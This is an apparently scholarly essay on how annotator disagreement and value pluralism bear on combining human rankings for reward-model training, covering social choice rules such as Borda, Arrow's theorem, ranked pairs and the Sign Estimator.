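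There is some evidence that filtering helps when all the rankings come from one AI judge. Devine trained a model on the half of the prompts whose responses GPT-4 had ranked most consistently, as measured by Kendall's W. In five of six languages on MT-Bench, a test of chat ability, it matched or beat a model trained on all the prompts. But GPT-4 Turbo graded the test, so the gain may partly reflect a closer fit to what GPT-4 models rate highly. And with only one judge, filtering could not remove any disagreement between people.

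*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the "much better" judgments, 291 of the 821 that had passed its quality checks, because slight preferences had been less consistent when 29 comparisons were repeated. This probably removed many guesses, but it also removed genuine but mild preferences.

Filtering is easier to justify in evaluation than in training. *Diverging Preferences* found that an AI judge declared a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref response pairs that divided annotators, about as often as when annotators agreed on a preference (73.1%). The paper also used a reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. For 21 of them, the choice was between answering and refusing, and WildBench's AI judge always favoured the model that answered. Removing such prompts from the benchmark stops it from penalising a developer for a defensible policy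 of refusing, but removing them from training data would leave the model with no examples of how people differ on the requests where its policy matters most.

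## When is disagreement evidence of different or plural values?

Annotators who keep disagreeing when asked again may hold different values. Researchers often call this pluralism, but the word covers two claims. One is that people value different things, which a survey can check. The other is value pluralism, the thesis that there are several basic values that don't reduce to one. This thesis is about what is valuable, so it could be true even if everyone agreed.

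In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) conflate people having different values with value pluralism when they call variation between annotators "an embodiment of pluralistic human values" and argue for preserving it as an end in itself. Their practical advice, such as releasing each annotator's answers separately, is sensible whether or not value pluralism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) likewise points out that one can defend tolerating different value systems without claiming that there are several basic values.

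### One basic value or several

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that goods such as liberty and equality conflict at a fundamental level, and that people sometimes can't make a reasoned choice between them. Monists think there is only one basic value, such as well-being or pleasure, and that friendship and knowledge are valuable because of what they contribute to it. Pluralists, who believe in several basic values, needn't be relativists, since they can still think that other people's values are mistaken.

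Either view is compatible with agreement or disagreement among annotators:

| | Annotators rank the responses alike | Annotators rank them differently |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness is the only basic value | They agree on which answer would do readers most good | They disagree on which answer would do readers most good |
| Truth and kindness are both basic values | They give truth and kindness the same weights | They give truth and kindness different weights |

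Two monists who both believe happiness is the only basic value could still rank the basic-income answers differently. One might expect the policy to make people happier, while the other expects it to leave them idle. They could also agree about its effects but disagree about how much a secure income and a worthwhile job each contribute to happiness.

Annotators who are all pluralists could also all give the ranking bacd. James Griffin argued that people can place very different goods on a single scale, according to how much each is worth to a life, even if no single value is common to them all. If he is right, a reward model can give each response one score even if monism is false, because the score can represent an overall judgment that weighs truth against kindness.

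### The monist's reply

Philosophers who defend pluralism rely mainly on how an individual experiences hard choices. Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams argued that someone who correctly picks the better of two options can still reasonably regret losing the other. An annotator might choose the answer with figures and still regret losing the balance of the one she rejected. Stocker thought monists can't explain this regret, because if only one thing matters, the worse option has nothing of value that the better one lacks.

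Thomas Hurka replied on the monists' behalf. A monist who cares only about pleasure will give ten units of it to one person rather than five to another, but can still regret that the second person gets none. In the same way, one option may contribute to well-being through knowledge and another through pleasure, so choosing either means losing something. The encyclopedia objects that this regret isn't moral, because on the monist's own view only the total amount of pleasure matters morally. But Hurka has at least explained why a sensible monist would feel regret.

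Monists also argue that their view is simpler and explains more. A pluralist's list of basic values doesn't explain why they are on it, whereas a monist can say that they all contribute to well-being. Patricia Marino responds that an explanation with fewer principles isn't better if there really are several values. Chang (2013) writes in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that most philosophers find monism implausible. She adds that the debate probably depends on how to count values, a question on which philosophers have made little progress.

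None of these arguments relies on the fact that people disagree. Pluralism can help explain disagreement, and John Kekes argues that it lets us attribute an unresolvable dispute to plural values rather than to the other side's wickedness. But monists can attribute the same dispute to different beliefs about what makes people happy, so a split among annotators is hardly evidence for either view.

### The small-improvement test

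A single person's preferences can pose a more direct problem for any method that gives each response one score. Two options are incomparable, as I use the term here, if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Chang reserves the word for a stricter case, in which no comparison of any kind holds between them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives an example from Joseph Raz, in which someone chooses between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. It doesn't seem to be, so the original careers don't seem equally good either. Chang named this the small-improvement argument.

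Economists and psychologists made similar arguments about preferences much earlier. R. Duncan Luce, whose choice axiom underlies the Plackett-Luce model, published one such argument in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

A developer can turn the argument into a test with three responses. Suppose an annotator has no preference between a, the balanced answer on basic income, and b, the answer with figures. The developer rewrites one confusing paragraph of a to make a slightly better version, a+. The annotator then compares all three pairs and can choose "neither" for each.

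| a or b? | a+ or a? | a+ or b? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | a+ | a+ | She may find a and b equally good |
| Neither | a+ | Neither | She isn't treating a and b as exactly equal |
| Neither | Neither | Neither | She didn't notice or care about the improvement, so the test is inconclusive |

The middle row shows the pattern in Raz's example. This pattern distinguishes exact equality from other reasons for pressing "neither", without asking annotators to choose between "equally good" and "can't compare" buttons. Annotators may interpret those two labels differently from one another.

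A full ranking can't record this pattern, even with ties. If b tied with both a and a+, then a would also tie with a+, but the annotator prefers a+.

A ranking without ties can be misleading. Suppose everyone has the preferences in the middle row, and each person ranks a+ above a and then inserts b at random in first, middle or last place. Response a will beat b in one-third of the rankings, while a+ will beat b in two-thirds. A developer would conclude that rewriting one paragraph had made the response clearly better than b instead of clearly worse, although nobody prefers either version to b. If the same people compared each version with b separately and guessed at random, both versions would win about 50% of the time.

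### Other explanations for "neither"

Philosophers disagree about what the small-improvement pattern shows. Some think that one option is better, or that the two are exactly equal, but that we don't know enough to tell. This is quite plausible for long AI responses. An annotator can easily notice a small improvement when comparing a with a+, because the texts are almost the same, but can easily miss it among the many differences between a+ and b. Arena's votes between versions of the same model show a similar effect.

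John Broome and others attribute the pattern to vagueness. There may be no definite answer to whether the lawyer's career is better, just as there may be none to whether a man with thinning hair is bald. On this view, it is neither true nor false that one career is better, whereas incomparability would make it false. Broome also argues that vagueness and incomparability can't coexist, but several philosophers have found counterexamples to a principle about comparisons that his argument depends on.

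Griffin and Derek Parfit proposed that options can be roughly equal. In Parfit's example, a poet and a novelist compete for a prize and neither is worse than the other. A second poet is slightly better than the first, but not necessarily better than the novelist. Parfit thought that such comparisons would remain imprecise even if we knew all the facts.

Chang argues for a fourth relation, parity, besides better, worse and equal. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and a small difference between neighbours shouldn't make a comparison impossible. This suggests that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too, even though neither is more creative and they aren't equally creative.

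A developer could build a similar series of responses by adding errors to response a until the annotator prefers response b, and then improving a until she prefers it to b. The range of versions for which she answers "neither" measures how rough the comparison is for her. If the range shrinks when she has more time or a summary of the facts, ignorance probably explains part of it. If it stays the same, the developer can't tell from her answers whether the cause is vagueness, rough equality, parity or strict incomparability, because any of the four could lead her to answer "neither". The distinction may not matter much to the developer, who could reasonably show her either response in all four cases.

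The question also needs to specify what "better" means. Chang argues that comparisons only make sense in some respect, such as accuracy or usefulness to a beginner. An annotator who chooses her own standard might compare a+ with a on clarity and a+ with b on evidence. Her answers could then fit the small-improvement pattern because she changed the standard between questions.

Finding incomparability wouldn't settle the debate between monists and pluralists either. Griffin is a pluralist but denies that plural values must be incomparable. A monist could accept incomparability if the one basic value came in different kinds, such as intellectual and bodily pleasure.

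### Fifteen thousand people and four responses

Surveys can provide much better evidence that people hold different values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the Meta study that introduced the Community Alignment dataset, also surveyed 15,000 people separately from the dataset's annotators. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

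The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and showed each participant a random 20. Participants chose their favourite of four short responses to each prompt they saw. Two responses expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B.

About 70% of the prompts used one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had identified in the World Values Survey:

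- **Traditional or secular-rational:** religion, family and authority at one end, and reason and openness to social change at the other.
- **Survival or self-expression:** economic and physical security at one end, and personal autonomy and tolerance at the other.

The researchers scored each choice 0 for the traditional or survival response, 0.5 for the balanced one and 1 for the secular-rational or self-expression one, then averaged each person's scores on each dimension. Most people were near the middle, but every country had a substantial number in each of the four corners formed by the two dimensions.

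The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and used GPT-4o to score the answers. In English, nearly every model's average fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. French, Italian and Portuguese answers tended toward the same corner but varied more, and some models' Hindi answers were closer to the traditional and survival ends. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so current models may score differently.

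The 41% figure comes from counting the people whose average scores were at least as high as the lowest model score on each dimension. It doesn't measure how often people would choose a model's answer, because someone who usually prefers traditional answers could still like a model's answer to a particular prompt.

The figure also leaves out every choice of the default Llama answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. The researchers excluded these choices because the default usually expressed self-expression or secular-rational values, so participants often had two such options and only one of the opposite kind. The correction is reasonable, but it discards most of the American data. When the researchers included the default, scores shifted towards self-expression, though many remained on the survival side.

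With so few choices left, chance could account for some of the differences between people. Each participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or roughly seven per dimension if the prompts were evenly divided. An American who chose the default 61% of the time would have about three scored choices per dimension. If everyone chose at random among the other three responses, about 30% of people with three scored choices would have an average score of at most 0.25 or at least 0.75. Comparing each person's scores on two halves of the prompts would show how much of the variation between people is stable.

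If participants had ranked all four responses instead of picking a favourite, the data would have preserved more of this information, because the researchers could have removed the default and kept the rest of each ranking. Rankings would also help interpret a score of 0.5, which could come from someone who always picks the balanced response or from someone who alternates between the two extremes. For people who always rank the balanced response first, their second choices would show which way they lean.

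### Why more responses may reveal little

Meta's researchers also measured how often a set of four responses included at least one that expressed a given value. When they drew the four responses independently from a model, on average 15% of sets included a traditional response and 30% included a survival one. When they asked the model to write four responses "that represent diverse values", without mentioning either dimension, the shares rose to 60% and 53%.

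Longer rankings are an inefficient way to make up the difference. If every response independently had the same chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4% when 15% of sets of four include a traditional response. Each set would then need 23 responses for 60% of sets to include one. Sets would have to be even larger if some prompts almost never produced a traditional response, because extra draws would add little for those prompts.

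The researchers call their method negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. To test whether it helps with training, they used prompts from PRISM, whose participants often discussed values and controversial topics with chatbots. They describe PRISM, whose opening responses came from 21 models, as the most diverse open preference dataset before theirs.

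In one experiment, Llama models were trained on PRISM data after the human choices were replaced with those of a GPT-4o judge that always favoured one value. The table shows how often the judge rated the smaller model, trained with DPO, as expressing that value more than the original model did. If training had no effect, the figure would be about 50%.

| Value the judge favoured | Independent responses from one model | PRISM's responses from 21 models | Diverse responses from one model |
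|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |

The judge had the same preference throughout, so disagreement between annotators can't explain the weak results in the first two columns. When responses tied on the chosen value, the researchers picked a winner arbitrarily, so training on those choices couldn't teach the model much about the value. They acknowledge that they have shown an improvement only on these two dimensions.

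In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found similar repetition in a wider range of open-ended requests. They asked 25 models for 50 responses each to "Write a metaphor about time". Most of the 1,250 responses compared time to a river, and a smaller cluster compared it to a weaver. Two models from the same company gave exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

They also generated 50 responses per model to each of 100 prompts and measured their similarity with embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same prompt was above 0.8, while responses paired at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so adding more models may not add much variety.

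These scores probably overstate how similar the responses are in their values. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so arguments for and against basic income could have similar embeddings. Jiang and colleagues caution that randomly paired responses aren't a matched baseline. A developer studying values would learn more by counting how many sets include a traditional answer.

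A model asked for responses that reflect diverse values may still leave some views out. In a pilot with about 200 people in each of the five countries, Meta's researchers invited participants to describe another answer if none of the responses suited them. A developer could add the most common suggestions to the set before asking a larger group to rank it.

### Country, politics and stated values

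The national averages in Meta's survey were surprisingly similar. Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions separate countries on questions about God, abortion and national pride, but they did not explain national differences in which chatbot responses people chose. Most of the variation was within countries. The researchers suggest this is because their prompts were everyday requests, such as travel advice, rather than political questions. Contested prompts might produce larger national differences.

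The most visible difference between countries was how often people chose the default answer, which ranged from 35% in India to 61% in the United States. This is hard to interpret because Indian participants may have liked the default's values less, or the translation may have made it less appealing to the half of them who read the responses in Hindi.

When asked their political orientation, 49% of Italian annotators for the Community Alignment dataset, 42% of French annotators and 26% of US annotators either preferred not to say or didn't think of themselves in those terms. The study doesn't relate these answers to the responses that people chose, so it doesn't show how much disagreement follows politics. Any later analysis by political orientation would have to leave out almost half of the Italian annotators or classify them another way.

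Annotators' own reasons may be more informative. Community Alignment includes a written explanation for 44% of its comparisons. One annotator preferred a response for its "measured advice" and for recognising that children develop at their own pace. A researcher could check whether people who give similar reasons also choose similar responses to new prompts. The explanations are imperfect evidence, since people can choose the response that was easiest to read and then invent a more respectable reason.

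Densely annotated data helps researchers distinguish disagreement about one prompt from differences that extend across prompts. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 independent judgments per example and found that people often disagreed about which of two good responses was better. That is enough to estimate the split on each example fairly well, but a split over two metaphors about time probably reflects literary taste rather than values. In PRISM, no two participants judged the same responses, so researchers can't measure how people split on a given example. Community Alignment combines shared prompts with a median of 26 conversations per person, so researchers can study both the split on a prompt and whether the same people divide the same way on other prompts.

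### Telling a value group from a taste for length

Suppose a mixture model finds that a third of annotators usually prefer traditional answers. If those answers also tend to be longer, these annotators may just like detail. Preference for detail appears to be one of the most common causes of disagreement in preference data. A developer shouldn't call these annotators a value group until she has separated their preference for detail from their preference for traditional answers.

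She could write a traditional answer and a secular one to the same prompt, each in a long and a short version, and ask people to rank all four. Consider two annotators who both like tradition and detail, but to different degrees:

| | Cares more about tradition | Cares more about detail |
|---|---|---|
| First | Traditional, long | Traditional, long |
| Second | Traditional, short | Secular, long |
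| Third | Secular, long | Traditional, short |
| Last | Secular, short | Secular, short |

The two annotators have the same favourite and the same least favourite, and they agree on five of the six pairs. If the developer asked only for the best response, their answers would be identical. They disagree only on whether the short traditional answer is better than the long secular one, where they have to choose between tradition and detail. A full ranking always includes that pair, while a developer who picks a pair at random would choose it only one time in six.

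One ranking could still be a mistake, so the pattern should recur when the same people rank the responses again and when they rank answers to other prompts. A group that shares traditional values should prefer advice that reflects them on weddings, careers and ageing parents, whatever the length of the response. Those values give the group no reason to agree about metaphors for time. If the group prefers long answers to all of these prompts and shows no consistent preference for tradition among answers of similar length, "prefers detail" describes it better.

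The boundary between values and taste isn't always clear. When Meta's researchers asked models for diverse answers to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", some responses supported taking a break and others encouraged a return to work. Someone who prefers the second kind may value hard work or may just like a brisker tone. Their rankings on prompts about retirement or holidays would help show which, as would their ranking of two equally brisk answers, one favouring rest and one favouring work.

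The developer also needs to rule out disagreement about facts. On basic income, two people may both want to reduce poverty but disagree about whether recipients would stop working. She could ask everyone to rank the responses, read the same summary of the pilot schemes, and then rank them again. If the groups largely disappear, different beliefs about the policy's effects probably divided them. If the groups remain, she can ask what people expect the policy to do, because some may not have believed the summary.

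## What should a single combined ranking preserve?

A developer who trains one model for everybody has to combine people's rankings into one, even when the disagreement is lasting and nobody is mistaken. Suppose people rank three answers to the basic-income prompt: a balanced one (a), one with figures (b), and one that makes the case for the policy (c). From best to worst, 60% of people rank them abc and 40% rank them bca. The minority put the balanced answer last because it never reaches a conclusion.

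Majority voting elects a, which beats each of the others by 60–40. The Borda count, with its one point for every response ranked below, elects b:

| Response | Points from each of the 60% | Points from each of the 40% | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

If the developer deletes c, response a gets 0.6 points per person and b gets 0.4, so a wins under Borda even though nobody has changed their mind about a or b.

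There are at least five things one might want an aggregation rule to respect:

- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers b to c, b should rank above c. Otherwise the developer could please everyone more by swapping them.
- **Majority preference:** if one response beats every other in a head-to-head vote, it should come first. Such a response is called the Condorcet winner, and if a rule picks anything else, most people would rather have the Condorcet winner.
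- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the order of a and b should depend only on how people order those two, and not on what else the model happened to generate.
- **Insensitivity to near-duplicates:** adding a paraphrase of b should not help or hurt b, because a paraphrase gives people no new choice.
- **Strength of preference:** a response that some people hate should lose to one that others like slightly less, because the first group has more at stake.

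The third requirement is the voting theorists' version of independence, not Luce's axiom.

### The case for each winner

The case for a is that 60% of people prefer it to both b and c. Option b comes out ahead only because c is among the options, and everyone ranks c below b.

The case for b is that nobody ranks it last, while 40% of people rank a last. If each step down a ranking lowers a person's satisfaction by the same amount, Borda points measure satisfaction, and b satisfies people more on average. But the same rankings could also come from unequal steps. If the majority find b almost as bad as c, and the minority see little difference among the three, a satisfies people more on average.

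In this example, everyone ranks c directly below b, as they would if c were a slightly worse paraphrase of b. If it is a paraphrase, Borda switched from a to b because the developer sampled one answer twice. If c is a distinct answer, the minority's preference for it over a is better evidence that they dislike a. A developer would have to read the responses to tell which is true.

Borda also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the 40% really hold the ranking bac. If they report it honestly, a wins with 1.6 points to b's 1.4. If they move a to the bottom, b wins. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) warn that annotators who train a reward model have the same incentive. Exaggeration is probably a bigger worry with public voters than with contractors, who have less reason to care which answer wins.

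### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for ranking three or more options can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of rankings from a finite group of two or more people, and always returns a transitive order, possibly with ties.
- It respects unanimity.
- It respects independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- It has no dictator, meaning one person whose preferences always prevail whatever the others want.

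Majority voting on each pair satisfies the last three but sometimes returns a cycle. Borda always returns an order but violates independence.

Arrow's theorem has a short proof for three people if the rule must treat all people alike and all responses alike. Suppose their rankings are abc, bca and cab. Majorities of 2–1 prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, which is a cycle. Independence means the rule can use only the votes on a pair to rank that pair, so it must treat all three 2–1 splits the same way. Siding with the majority each time gives a cycle, and so does siding with the minority. The only other option is to call every 2–1 split a tie. But if the rankings are abc, abc and cab, the rule then ties c with both a and b, so a and b must also be tied, even though all three people prefer a to b. Arrow's full proof replaces equal treatment with the much weaker condition that there is no dictator.

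The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that guarantees in this field typically address the worst case and ignore which preferences real populations have. For example, when people disagree along a single dimension, majority votes produce a consistent order. The theorem also covers only rules that rely on orderings alone. It would not apply to a rule that ranked responses by average satisfaction, but the developer would have to measure satisfaction and compare it between people.

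### How OpenAssistant merged rankings

Most AI developers who collect rankings don't publish how they merge them. One exception is OpenAssistant, a volunteer project described by Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*. More than 13,500 people wrote, rated and ranked messages in 35 languages, and the project required three rankings for each set of replies. It merged them with a version of ranked pairs, a rule published by Nicolaus Tideman in 1987:

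1. For each pair of replies, count how many people prefer each one.
2. Sort the winning sides from the largest majority to the smallest.
3. Accept them in that order, skipping any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted.
4. Put first the reply that no other reply beats, remove it, and repeat.

In the 60/40 example, the rule accepts b over c (100%), then a over b and a over c (60% each), and returns the ranking abc. It ranks a first whether or not c is present.

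A cycle shows what the rule discards. Suppose 40% of people rank three replies abc, 35% bca and 25% cab.

| Majority | Size | Action |
|---|---|---|
| b over c | 75% | Accept |
| a over b | 65% | Accept |
| c over a | 60% | Skip, because it would complete a cycle |

The result is abc, so c ends up last although 60% of people prefer it to the winner. Any ranking has to overrule at least one majority in a cycle, and overruling the smallest is reasonable. With only three annotators, though, a three-way cycle can occur only if every vote in it is 2–1, so the majorities are all the same size and an arbitrary tie-break decides which one to overrule.

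This may not have happened often. Under the settings that Kilcher and colleagues list, each message had at most two replies, and for two replies the ranked pairs method is the same as a majority vote. The settings varied during the project, so some sets of replies were larger.

OpenAssistant lost more information when it then split each merged order back into pairs to train its reward model, as OpenAI had done with InstructGPT's individual rankings. A reply that won 2–1 now looked the same as one that won 3–0. Losing that difference is easier to defend here than in a study of values, because the guidelines told volunteers to rank replies by how well they followed the project's rules, not by personal beliefs.

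### Why reward models follow the Borda count

Most developers pool everyone's pairwise votes and fit a Bradley-Terry model without ever choosing an aggregation rule. This procedure ranks responses by Borda count.

The reason is that a Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each response's average win rate against the others. If r(y) is the score of response y, σ turns score gaps into predicted vote shares as before, and every pair gets the same number of votes, then for every y:

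sum of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over the other responses z = sum of the actual vote shares for y over z

The right-hand side is y's Borda count per person. The left-hand side is the total the model predicts, which is higher for responses with higher scores. The scores must therefore rank the responses by Borda count.

In the 60/40 example, the fitted weights are about 1 for a, 1.36 for b and 0.29 for c. The model predicts that 58% of people will prefer b to a, but 40% do. It gets this pair wrong because it has to match b's overall record, which includes a unanimous win over c.

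Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the result assuming unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each response any score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends it to DPO's implicit scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the central equation to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess tournaments in the 1920s.

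A developer can change the rule for combining rankings without noticing. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers replace the votes on each pair of responses with the majority's answer before training. This gives the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. In the example, a wins two, b wins one and c wins none, so a step that looks like cleaning the data changes the winner from b to a.

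The winner can also depend on how often each response appears in the data. If a and b are equally common, training on all the votes favours b only when c makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equal groups of users in which raising the share of a third response from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. This dependence remains even with unlimited votes of the same kind.

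Halpern and colleagues describe a partial remedy from Procaccia and colleagues, who weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closest to it. If c is a near-copy of b, then a gets a weight of about a half and the other two about a quarter each. If people split evenly between b and c, the weighted Borda scores are 0.55 for a and 0.45 for b, so a wins, as it would without the copy. If everyone notices that b is slightly better than c, however, b scores 0.575 and wins despite the weighting. The proof that the method works assumes that votes between near-copies are nearly tied, but Arena's voters separate versions of the same model more sharply than that.

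Borda's supporters would say that it finds responses most people find acceptable, while its critics say that it rewards blandness. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly favour long summaries, a third strongly favour short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the highest Borda count but the lowest average reward, 1 against 1.33 for the others. They beat each rival with only 50.3% of the vote, but a developer who trains hard enough on the scores can turn that small gap into a large change in behaviour.

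The same averaging happens when annotators follow different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. It scored the harmful response above the safe one on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into misbehaving. A model trained only on the harmlessness half did so on 3.7%. The researchers then trained a model that gave each response a range of scores instead of one. Judging responses by the bottom of the range cut the rate to 13.4% but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. The range helped because responses that were helpful but harmful had widely varying scores.

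### Why average satisfaction stays hidden

If strength of preference matters, the obvious target is the response with the highest average utility, where utility measures how much a person values a response. Even an unlimited number of anonymous pairwise votes isn't enough to identify that response.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example with two groups. Suppose 70% of people value response a one unit more than b, and 30% value it three units less. Then b has the higher average utility, because the average value of a relative to b is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. If each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, a gets 73% of the first group's votes and 5% of the second's, or 52.6% overall. A population in which everyone values a about 0.1 units more than b would produce the same vote share, even though a has the higher average utility there.

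Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result and illustrate the harm with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. The reward model learns to favor answers that leave the grants out. Those answers please the majority slightly more but badly hurt the students who need the grants.

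Borda order still matches average utility if people's departures from the average are independent for each response and share a reasonably ordinary distribution. This is plausible for random errors but not for two opposed camps, whose departures vary from response to response. Let η measure how reliably people choose what they value more, and let utilities run from 0 to 1. Halpern and colleagues also show that when η is large, the best response can, in the worst case, have at least about η times the average utility of the Borda winner. No rule that uses one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee a ratio below about η/2.

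Developers may have reason not to recover strength of preference in full. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. A rule that gives stronger preferences more weight also rewards people who exaggerate theirs.

Linking each user's answers helps with the measurement. Shirali and colleagues show that a second comparison by the same user is enough to correct DPO approximately towards average reward. They also found an exact correction for the case where every type of user judges every pair, but it learns only from pairs on which all the types agree. They prove that no exact method that trains the language model directly can use the other pairs.

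### When training overrules everybody

If every annotator prefers one response to another, Borda always ranks the preferred response higher, so a reward model that can give each response any score does too. Real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, and this restriction can make them fail to respect even a unanimous preference.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They test two requirements, unanimity (which they call Pareto optimality) and pairwise majority consistency. Pairwise majority consistency means that if the majority votes form an order that some choice of weights could produce, the result should be that order. They prove that Bradley-Terry training can violate both requirements, even when every annotator ranks every response, and so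 can any method that minimises a similar convex penalty.

The cause is easiest to see with one annotator, as in a construction from *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026). Suppose she gives evidence a weight of 0.5 and clarity a weight of 1, and the developer limits the size of the trained weights by requiring their squares to add up to 1.

| Response | Evidence | Clarity | Her score | Trained score |
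|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

Her ranking is acb, but training returns abc. Two of her three comparisons involve a large gap in evidence, so the best fit puts almost all the available weight on evidence and gets the small difference between b and c wrong. With several annotators, disagreement creates a limit without the developer imposing one, because a large score gap on a disputed pair incurs a heavy penalty for each annotator who ranked the pair the other way.

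Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of any fixed width, if their parameters are bounded. Better data may help more. They also show that weighted sums satisfy unanimity in an idealised setting where comparisons point equally in all directions and have equal gaps, although majority consistency can still fail.

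It is unclear how much this matters in practice, since a large group of annotators will rarely be unanimous about anything contested. Hollender and Kraiczy think it matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A model could then rank one response above another that is better on every principle.

Ge and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies both requirements. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that some weights could put there without overruling a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the most head-to-head wins. The rule assumes that a weighted sum can represent each annotator's ranking. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that assumption. They let each response's score depart from the weighted sum but keep the departures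 small. They remove enough majority preferences to break any cycles but never remove a unanimous one. A developer can't calculate these departures for new responses, so only the weighted sum is usable after training. On a dataset of real preferences, the weighted sum from a version of their method had 16% fewer violations than ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

### The Sign Estimator

Aouad and colleagues try to recover the order of average utilities by changing how training counts errors. They show that the standard method, under some assumptions about the data, weights each person by how uncertain her choices are, so the people with the firmest views count least. Someone who chooses one response 95% of the time gets about a fifth of the weight of someone who chooses at random (0.95 × 0.05 against 0.5 × 0.5).

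Their Sign Estimator counts only whether the scores put each pair in the order the annotator chose, ignoring how far apart the scores are. If each response can have any score, this finds the order that contradicts the fewest pairwise votes, which is the order chosen by the Kemeny rule in voting theory. In the 60/40 example, the order abc contradicts 0.8 votes per person, bac contradicts 1.0 and bca 1.2, so the estimator ranks a first.

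The Sign Estimator recovers the order of average utilities if tastes are symmetric, meaning that for every departure from the average, the opposite departure is equally common. The majority on each pair then prefers the response with the higher average utility. The models economists use most often for varied tastes meet this assumption, but it fails when a majority has a mild preference and a minority has a strong opposite one. In the 70/30 example, the Sign Estimator picks a, like the standard method, although b is better on average.

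Aouad and colleagues tested the Sign Estimator on 200 simulated people, each played by GPT-4o-mini using a real person's survey answers. On 43,834 pairs, the standard method disagreed with the population's average utilities about 12% of the time and the Sign Estimator about 8%. The Sign Estimator also beat a mixture model that linked each person's answers. The version of *The Sign Estimator* presented at a 2026 conference also reports better predictions than the standard method on real human feedback. These results suggest that the symmetry assumption needn't hold exactly, though simulated people may be less sharply divided than real ones.

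### Which rules need full rankings?

Most of these rules would reach the same verdict if the developer threw away the rankings and kept only the pairwise vote shares.

| Rule | Winner in the 60/40 example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Borda, or Bradley-Terry and DPO on all votes | b | Pairwise vote shares |
| Copeland, or Bradley-Terry on majority labels | a | The winner of each pair |
| Ranked pairs | a | Pairwise vote shares |
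| Sign Estimator | a | Pairwise vote shares |
| Rule of Ge and colleagues | a, if the features allow it | The winner of each pair, and which wins are unanimous |
| Plurality (most first places) | a | First choices from the full set |
| Veto (fewest last places) | b | Last choices from the full set |
| Instant runoff | a | Full rankings |

To see richer data change a verdict, take the two populations from earlier that have identical vote shares on all six pairs of basic-income answers:

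| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 40% bacd, 35% cabd, 25% dabc | 50% abcd, 15% bacd, 10% cabd, 25% dcba |
| Borda and ranked pairs | a | a |
| Instant runoff | b | a |

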